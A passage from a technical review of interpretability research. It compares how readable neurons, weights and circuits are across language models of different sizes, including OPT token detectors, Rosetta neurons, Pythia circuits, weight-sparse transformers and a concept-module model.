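Many neurons in large models also remain hard to describe, even when a strong model writes the descriptions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) covers Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model released in 2024. Researchers inspected 50 random neurons by hand and found that they typically fired in several unrelated contexts. Claude 3 Opus, a more capable model, then described 100 random neurons and 100 random autoencoder features. Its descriptions predicted the features' activations significantly better than the neurons'. The comparison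 doesn't include a small model, so it doesn't show that size made the neurons hard to describe.

### Neurons that detect one word, and neurons that never fire

Counting neurons by fixed rules doesn't require an explainer. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) applies this method to OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT's activation function sets every negative input to zero, so each neuron is either on or off at any token. A neuron counted as dead if it never switched on in more than 20 million tokens of varied text.

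Larger models had more dead neurons, and all the dead neurons were in the first half of the network. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, over 70% of neurons were dead. Some of these neurons may respond only to very rare patterns. A neuron that fires once in 100 million tokens on average has an 82% chance of staying off for 20 million tokens.

To find neurons that detect particular tokens, the researchers applied three rules:

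1. At most five different tokens account for 95% of the neuron's activations.
2. Of these, only tokens that switch the neuron on at least 95% of the time they occur count as detected.
3. The detected tokens together account for at least 95% of the neuron's activations.

The second rule requires high recall and the third high precision, so this is a much stricter test than reading six sentences. The largest model had 5,351 such neurons, more than the smaller models. One of them fires on different forms of "weather", and another on "he", "him" and "himself". Detectors for phrases of two or three tokens also became more common with model size.

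Over 80% of these neurons also lower the score of the tokens that activate them. The "weather" neuron raises the scores of "patterns" and "conditions", which often follow "weather", and lowers the score of "weather" itself. Researchers can describe both what activates a neuron like this and what its output does.

Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers mostly handle words and short phrases. Only a limited number of these are common, so a model with more neurons can have a dedicated neuron for more of them. The capacity argument predicts the same result when the number of features stays fixed. In later layers, there are so many possible meanings that even the biggest model doesn't have enough neurons for each to have its own.

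Token detectors make up only 0.2% of the largest model's roughly 2.4 million neurons, so a typical neuron in that model may still be unclear. Many neurons that aren't token detectors may also have clear roles, but ones too complex for these rules to identify.

The smaller models had clearer neurons for tracking position. In the second layer of the 125-million-parameter model, ten neurons each switched on only in certain ranges of positions, regardless of the text. Their ranges were shifted copies of each other and together covered all 2,048 positions. Neurons with this on-and-off pattern were the most common type of positional neuron in models below 6.7 billion parameters, but larger models had none.

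The 350-million-parameter OPT model didn't fit the trend with size. It had no dead neurons, and its neurons weren't specialised for a few tokens as the other models' neurons were. It applies layer normalisation after attention and the MLP, while the other models apply it before. This design choice seems to have affected its neurons more than the difference in size did.

### More shared neurons, but a smaller share

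Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, offer a way to reconcile the conflicting trends. They looked for neurons that appear in independently trained models, as Gurnee and colleagues did with universal neurons. They compared models of similar size from different families, such as OPT and Pythia, on 10 million tokens. They called two neurons Rosetta neurons if each was the neuron in its own model whose activations correlated most strongly with the other's.

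The number of Rosetta neurons followed a power law:

R = c × Nᵅ

where N is the number of neurons in the model and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. The models ranged from roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters, or from 40,000 to 2 million neurons. With α = 0.6, a model with 50 times as many neurons has about ten times as many Rosetta neurons, but they make up only about a fifth as large a share. The pattern did not appear in untrained networks, so the matching procedure alone can't have produced it.

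Pythia's Rosetta neurons also became more selective as the models grew. Dravid and colleagues measured selectivity by whether a neuron's output points strongly towards a few tokens in the vocabulary or weakly towards many. The selectivity of Pythia's other neurons stayed close to zero at every model size.

They explain both results with a mathematical model in which features compete for a limited number of neurons. Features have ranks r = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and their importance falls in proportion to r^(−β). The network divides its capacity to get the most benefit, with diminishing returns from making an already clear feature clearer. The best solution is

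sᵣ = (r₀ / r)^β − 1 for r < r₀, and sᵣ = 0 otherwise

Here sᵣ is how strongly feature *r* stands out from the other features in its best neuron. The cutoff r₀ grows in proportion to N^(1/β). With β = 2, four times as many neurons double the cutoff:

| Rank of feature | sᵣ with r₀ = 100 | sᵣ with four times as many neurons (r₀ = 200) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99 | 399 |
| 50 | 3 | 15 |
| 100 | 0 | 3 |
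| 200 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a feature produces a matching neuron in another model only if its value is at least 3. The number of matching neurons then rises from 50 to 100, but their share halves because the total number of neurons quadruples. The most important features become much clearer, while less important ones remain mixed together.

On this account, the number of Rosetta neurons grows with model size, which supports Nathan Labenz's view of large models, while their share falls, which fits Eldan and Li's. But the Rosetta neurons in the smaller models were less selective, so a small model may have a larger share of recognisable neurons, with each one less clear.

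If the power law held down to 2,048 neurons, the number in the model that Eldan and Li examined, the share of Rosetta neurons would be about two to four times as large as in the smallest model tested. But 2,048 neurons is far below the measured range, and Eldan and Li's model was trained on different text.

Dravid and colleagues used a single Rosetta neuron in Pythia 6.9B to pick out JavaScript from code in several programming languages, with an F1 score of 0.98. Another neuron that fires on JavaScript but has no match in OPT scored 0.09, compared with 0.06 for choosing at random. The team selected this case as an illustration, so other Rosetta neurons may be less selective.

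In human tests on vision models, networks that were larger or trained on more images were also no easier to interpret. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann et al., 2023) reports more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine image networks, collected to measure how well example images and other common explanations helped people understand each unit. Results from Dravid and colleagues suggest a reason. GPT-5.4 judged whether the images that most strongly activated each neuron in a family of vision models showed one coherent feature. As the models grew, coherent features became more common among Rosetta neurons and less common among the rest. A sample containing both groups could therefore show no overall improvement.

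### When removing agent neurons helps

Most of these comparisons start at about 100 million parameters, the upper limit of what counts as small here. Besides its GPT-2 comparison, *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* covers four smaller models trained on the same Wikipedia text, with 0.4 to 57 million parameters outside the embeddings. The researchers identified neurons associated with a particular role, set their weights to zero, trained each model to answer questions about who did what, and measured the change in F1 for questions about that role.

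| Parameters outside embeddings | Agent neurons removed | Time neurons removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | −2.9 points | −2.4 points |
| 3.2 million | −1.9 points | −4.9 points |
| 18.9 million | +1.9 points | −2.4 points |
| 56.7 million | +14.4 points | −4.9 points |

Time neurons respond to expressions such as "yesterday", and removing them lowered performance at every model size. Removing agent neurons lowered performance in the two smaller models but raised it in the two larger ones, which suggests that agent neurons were interfering with the task in the larger models. If so, a neuron's label could be correct but still give the wrong idea of how the neuron affects the model.

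But the evidence for a reversal is weak. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the largest model scored only 9.6% on agent questions before the removal. The procedure also selected at most 20 neurons per layer at every size, which is up to 4% of a layer in the smallest model but less than 1% in the largest. Removing them should therefore do less damage in the largest model even if each neuron works the same way. The reversal did not appear in GPT-2, where the researchers repeated the runs five times.

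### Circuits that keep their steps but change their heads

Findings from a small model can apply to a larger one even if the individual neurons differ, as long as both models solve the task in the same way. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tested this with Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They searched for circuits at many points during training on 300 billion tokens.

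One of the researchers' four tasks is to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They scored the connections between attention heads and MLPs by importance, then looked for the smallest set that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. To test a set, they replaced the activations on the other connections with those from a version of the sentence in which Mary gives the drink.

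In the models that learned the task, the circuit has three main steps:

1. Some heads, including induction heads, detect that "John" has appeared twice.
2. Other heads use this information to steer attention away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of "John".

Different heads carried out these steps at different points in training. In Pythia 160M, one head in an early layer began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over the function, and the model's performance barely changed. Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the performance depended on each step. The values were generally above 50% and did not shift dramatically when heads changed roles.

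The same steps appeared in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, with some differences. For example, Pythia 160M lacks a type of head that detects repeated words in the larger models. Pythia 70M never learned the task, so it has no circuit to compare.

Larger models also tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the number of heads and MLPs in the circuit was 0.9 for comparing years, 0.72 for both the task with names and subject–verb agreement, and 0.6 for choosing a pronoun. Only the correlation for comparing years is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, because Pythia has only six models in this size range and a correlation across six points needs to reach about 0.81.

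A researcher can therefore use a small model to learn which types of head to look for and how they might work together. The researcher still has to find those heads in the larger model and should expect more of them. The study provides much less evidence about neurons because it treats each MLP as a single part. Tigges and colleagues also warn that harder tasks could have several solutions, so models of different sizes might learn different ones.

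### Why the comparisons give different answers

Suppose a small model has 1,000 neurons, of which 200 are clear, and a large model has 100,000, of which 5,000 are clear. A randomly chosen neuron is more likely to be clear in the small model (20% versus 5%), but a search for clear neurons would find 25 times as many in the large one. Someone trying to explain every neuron would still have 800 unclear ones left in the small model and 95,000 in the large one.

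Average explanation scores and the human tests on vision models are closest to assessing neurons picked at random, so they don't favour large models. Counting token detectors is closer to searching for particular kinds of neurons, as is the sparse probing that found some features represented more cleanly in larger Pythia models. Circuit size and the effects of removing neurons relate more to coverage, where small models usually have an advantage.

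Even with the same measure and the same training text, it is hard to vary only a model's size. Larger Pythia models had more Rosetta neurons for code and mathematics than smaller ones, although all were trained on the same data. A larger model could therefore represent every feature it shares with a smaller one more clearly but still score lower on average, because it also learns many other features that remain mixed together. Comparing neurons for the same features across sizes would avoid this problem.

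Three Pythia models could help separate the effects of depth and width. Pythia 1B and 1.4B have the same width, but the 1B model has 16 layers and the 1.4B model has 24. Pythia 410M also has 24 layers but is half as wide. If Bills and colleagues' scores fall with size mainly because later layers are harder to describe, neurons in the 1.4B model should score worse on average than those in the 1B model, but about the same as those in the 410M model.

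## Experiments that train models to be readable at several sizes

The models compared so far were trained only to predict text, and any heads or neurons that were easy to interpret were a by-product. Some teams have changed the training to make models easier to interpret, and have tried this at several sizes. These experiments can vary a model's total size and its number of working connections separately, whereas in an ordinary model the two change together.

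### Forcing weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero. In an ordinary (dense) model, every neuron reads from every coordinate of the residual stream. A neuron with only a few nonzero weights can read from only a few coordinates, so spreading one concept over many coordinates would use up scarce connections.

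After every training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They began with a dense model and, over the first half of training, lowered the share of weights they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero by the end. They also allowed at most a quarter of activations to be nonzero at each point in the network.

The training text was Python code written by language models, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive. The team took this idea from Eldan and Li but did not test how much the simplicity contributed to their results.

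### Counting the connections a task needs

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations of some code. In one, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

For each task, Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest circuit that could perform it. The nodes of a circuit are single neurons, single coordinates of a head's queries, keys and values, and the points where a layer reads or writes one coordinate of the residual stream. Each node has a switch, and turning a node off fixes its activation at its average over the training text. A second training procedure adjusts the switches, with a penalty for every node left on, much like the gates that Voita and colleagues used to prune attention heads. The usual target was a task loss of 0.15, which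 is the loss from giving the right continuation a probability of 86% every time. They then counted the circuit's edges, which are the nonzero weights between the remaining nodes, and averaged the counts across tasks.

Circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model that predicted code about equally well. The full sparse model performed much worse on a task when the nodes in that task's circuit were switched off, so it depended on them.

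Counting edges favours sparse models, however. If a circuit contains five residual coordinates and four neurons that read from them, a dense model has 20 edges connecting the two groups, while a sparse one might have five. Fewer edges make a circuit easier to trace, but the sixteenfold difference doesn't show that sparse models need fewer neurons for each task.

### How one model closes a quotation

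The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and nine edges, few enough to describe completely. It works in two steps:

1. At the opening quotation mark, two neurons in the first MLP become active. One is positive for both single and double quotation marks, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
2. At the end of the string, a later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as a key and the second's as a value. The head therefore finds the opening mark and copies its type.

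Suppose the opening mark receives 98% of the attention. If its value is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, and the other tokens have values of 0, the head outputs +0.98 or −0.98. The sign determines which mark the model writes.

This is a semantic head, like Eldan and Li's "banana" head, but it also comes with an explanation of what it passes on and how the model uses it. The explanation is slightly simplified because it treats the head's query as constant. Holding the query constant on all kinds of code did about 18% as much damage as removing the head's output.

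Gao and colleagues also used their account of a second circuit to predict the model's mistakes. In this circuit, a head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and the model uses that average to choose whether to close a list with one bracket or two. Two opening brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, which is lower than the 0.1 for one bracket in ten tokens. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it did, even with the whole network running. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

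The researchers hand-picked three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day studying each. In circuits for harder tasks, some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other things.

### Why extra width helped

Gao and colleagues varied the width of their models and the number of nonzero weights separately, while keeping the number of layers constant. In some experiments, they also trained for longer.

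| Change | Prediction of code | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same total size | Worse | Smaller |
| Larger total size, same number of nonzero weights | Better | Smaller |
| More training text, same model | Better | Usually larger |

The second row is the important one for the question of size, because the larger model was both more capable and easier to interpret.

One reason is that each neuron has fewer connections. Suppose 40,000 nonzero weights connect 1,000 residual coordinates to 4,000 neurons, an average of ten per neuron. If the width doubles, the same 40,000 weights are spread over 8,000 neurons, an average of five each. The wider model also has more coordinates and neurons, so features don't have to share them as much.

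In a wider model, there are also more places for each nonzero weight. The matrix in this example grows from 4 million to 16 million positions. The larger model can do everything the smaller one can, by leaving the added neurons unused, and can also use arrangements of weights that don't fit in the smaller one.

Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and a year later *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still lists this as a challenge. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors multiply solid blocks of numbers quickly, but they lose most of that speed when the nonzero weights are scattered.

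### Do the circuits match what the model does?

A pruned circuit can solve a task differently from the full model. The search accepts any set of nodes that reaches the target loss, and fixing the other nodes at their averages may create conditions that never occur when the model runs normally. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main experiments with similar results, but also found evidence that the circuits differ from the full model's computation.

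Gao and colleagues had acknowledged part of this problem. If a node is irrelevant to a task, replacing its activation with one from any other piece of code should not hurt performance. In early tests, their circuits performed much worse with these replacements than with average activations. Circuit size is therefore better evidence that the model contains a small circuit that can produce the answer than that the model relies on that circuit alone.

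### Testing weights one at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) took single weights from the MLPs of four models and asked whether a short description could identify when each weight matters. They did not choose tasks in advance.

For each weight, they set it to zero and recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote 100 candidate descriptions as short computer programs, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'". Two checks measured how well each description fitted:

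recovery = 1 − (L_fits − L₀) / (L_removed − L₀)

inverse = 1 − (L_elsewhere − L₀) / (L_removed − L₀)

Here L₀ is the original model's loss and L_removed is the loss with the weight set to zero everywhere. L_fits is the loss when the weight is active only where the description applies, and L_elsewhere is the loss when it is active only where the description doesn't apply.

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If restoring the weight only where the description applies lowers the loss to 2.001, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it only elsewhere lowers the loss to 2.009, the inverse is 0.1. A description passed if its recovery was at least 0.75, its inverse was at most 0.25, and it applied to no more than half of all tokens. The last condition excluded descriptions that apply almost everywhere.

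The researchers then tested each weight's best description on ten new text samples. The table gives the share of nonzero weights whose description passed on the original text, and the share whose description passed reliably on the new samples.

| Model | Training text | Original text | New samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | SimpleStories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
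| Drori's dense model | SimpleStories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M (dense) | The Pile | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. Many descriptions of dense weights fitted only the text the language model had used to write them, so the sparse model's advantage would have looked much smaller without the new samples. The four models ranked in the same order whichever of four language models wrote the descriptions, although the percentages varied by up to about 30 points.

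A higher share of the sparse story model's nonzero weights can be described, but the dense model has more describable weights in total. About 98% of the sparse model's weights are zero, so about 200 of every 10,000 are nonzero, and about 19 of those would pass. In the dense model, all 10,000 are nonzero and about 150 would pass. But the sparse model would have far fewer weights left to explain, about 180 compared with 9,850.

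Weights that failed may still have clear roles. One weight in the quotation circuit scored −0.98 when descriptions could refer only to the current token, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. The score rose to 0.83 when descriptions could also mention the previous eight tokens. The programs also could not easily describe meaning or sentence structure, so the pass rates are probably too low. Even a weight that passed is only partly explained, because the description covers when the weight matters but not what it does.

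### A neuron for verbs of speaking

One neuron in Drori's sparse story model resembles those Eldan and Li described. Its activation is highest on verbs of speaking, such as "announced", "whispered" and "said", and lowest on "is" and "are".

The neuron has 86 nonzero input weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the 20 with the strongest effects and grouped them by their descriptions:

| Number of weights | What they respond to |
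|---|---|
| 6 | Verbs of speaking, which they push the neuron towards |
| 3 | Mostly verbs of thinking, such as "believed", which they push it away from |
| 1 | "Would" and "could", which it pushes the neuron away from |
| 7 | Commas and full stops |
| 3 | Narrower patterns, such as the word "as" |

Some of these descriptions are weak, and the one for "would" and "could" scored only 0.27. Still, the list shows that the neuron separates speaking from thinking, and that the model actively suppresses it on "believed". Top-activating examples could not show this suppression, because they include only sentences in which the neuron fires.

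This is the closest any of these experiments comes to Eldan and Li's claim about grammatical roles, but it does not test that claim. "Said" and "believed" usually have the same role in a sentence, so the neuron seems to respond to meaning more than to grammar. The researchers found no description like "this token is the subject of the sentence", but programs that look only at nearby tokens could hardly have expressed one.

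### Adding a layer of named concepts

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, took a different approach at the company Guide Labs. They left the transformer's weights dense and added a concept module between its last block and the unembedding matrix. The module splits the final vector h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, is a weighted sum of directions for about 33,000 named concepts, such as "academic and commercial publishing". The module learns to detect these concepts from labels that another model attached to passages of text. The second part, u, is a similar sum for about three times as many unnamed concepts that the model learns on its own. The remainder, ε, is whatever the first two leave out.

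The unembedding matrix acts on each part separately, so the score for any next token is exactly the sum of the contributions from the named concepts, the unnamed concepts and the remainder. If these contributions are 3, 2.5 and 0.5 points, the concepts together account for 92% of the score, but the named ones account for only half.

Madsen and colleagues trained models of many sizes, with total computation varying by a factor of about 1,000. Some of the models predicted the next token in the usual way. Others were diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens within a block of text. The team tracked four metrics:

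- **Concept loss** measures errors in detecting the named concepts in new text.
- **Independence loss** measures how much the named and unnamed parts overlap.
- **Concept contribution** is the share of a token's score that comes from concepts and not from the remainder.
- **Known concept alignment** is a rating from 1 to 5, given by a language model, of how well a concept's name matches the words it promotes.

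All four improved with more computation in both kinds of model. For a fixed amount of computation, the two losses improved mainly with more parameters, while alignment improved mainly with more training text.

Every model had to use the same 33,000 concepts, which put the smallest models at a disadvantage. The concept module makes up about 89% of the parameters when the rest of the model has 10 million, but only about 4% when the rest has 8 billion. Some of the improvement with size may therefore come from the set of concepts being far too big for the small models. Giving small models a smaller set would test this.

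### What the 8-billion-parameter model showed

Madsen and colleagues used the smaller models to predict the metrics of Steerling-8B, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. They made one set of predictions from total computation and another from the numbers of parameters and training tokens.

| Metric | Better if | Predicted from computation | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
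| Concept loss | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | Lower | 2.157 | 0.624 | 1.550 |
| Concept contribution | Higher | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Known concept alignment | Higher | 3.870 | 3.967 | 3.770 |

Independence loss was lower than the prediction based on computation but more than twice as high as the other prediction, which came from a formula that fitted the smaller models considerably better. Madsen and colleagues emphasise the first comparison.

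The concept loss is also less impressive than it looks, because nearly all of the 33,000 concepts are absent from any one passage. If a typical passage contained ten of them (an invented figure), a model that gave every concept the same tiny probability everywhere would already have a loss of about 0.003.

Independence loss rose sharply in the last third of the main training run, which the team attributes partly to masking too many tokens. Their small-scale tests had not shown this problem. They also tried to steer the model by amplifying chosen concepts. This expressed the concepts slightly more strongly than asking for them in a prompt (1.07 out of 2, compared with 0.91), but the writing quality was lower (0.97, compared with 1.59). The team trained the model on a further 150 billion tokens to try to correct these weaknesses. The final model came within about 10% of the average benchmark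 performance of similar-sized open models trained with two to 16 times as much computation.

Guide Labs built the models, the concept library and the metrics. All four metrics apply to the added module. They show which concepts influence a word, but not how the heads and neurons in the preceding blocks detected those concepts. An ordinary model has no such module, so the metrics can't show whether its parts become easier to interpret as the model gets larger, which the explanation scores of ordinary neurons were meant to show.

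### What carries over to ordinary small models

The sparse models show most clearly that "small" can refer to either a model's total size or its number of nonzero weights, a distinction that also matters for ordinary models. Many of Gao and colleagues' models have eight layers and a width of 2,048, so their blocks have about 403 million weights. If only one in 1,000 of those weights is nonzero, about 400,000 are nonzero in total. The model in which Eldan and Li studied neurons also has eight layers, but its blocks contain about 393,000 weights, nearly all of them nonzero.

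The two models have almost the same number of nonzero weights, but the sparse one spreads them over 65,536 neurons and the TinyStories model over 2,048. If the trend that Gao and colleagues found continues down to models with no zero weights, the TinyStories model should have larger circuits than the sparse model when both are trained on the same text. This is because it has fewer neurons, even though having few weights would help keep its circuits small.

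It is less certain that sparse and dense models compute in similar ways. Gao and colleagues tested this by training a sparse model alongside a dense one and learning to translate between their activations. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and applied the translated change to the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single mark instead of a double one. A similar experiment with colons at the ends of lines had a weaker effect. Both experiments used the same four-layer dense model, trained on code.
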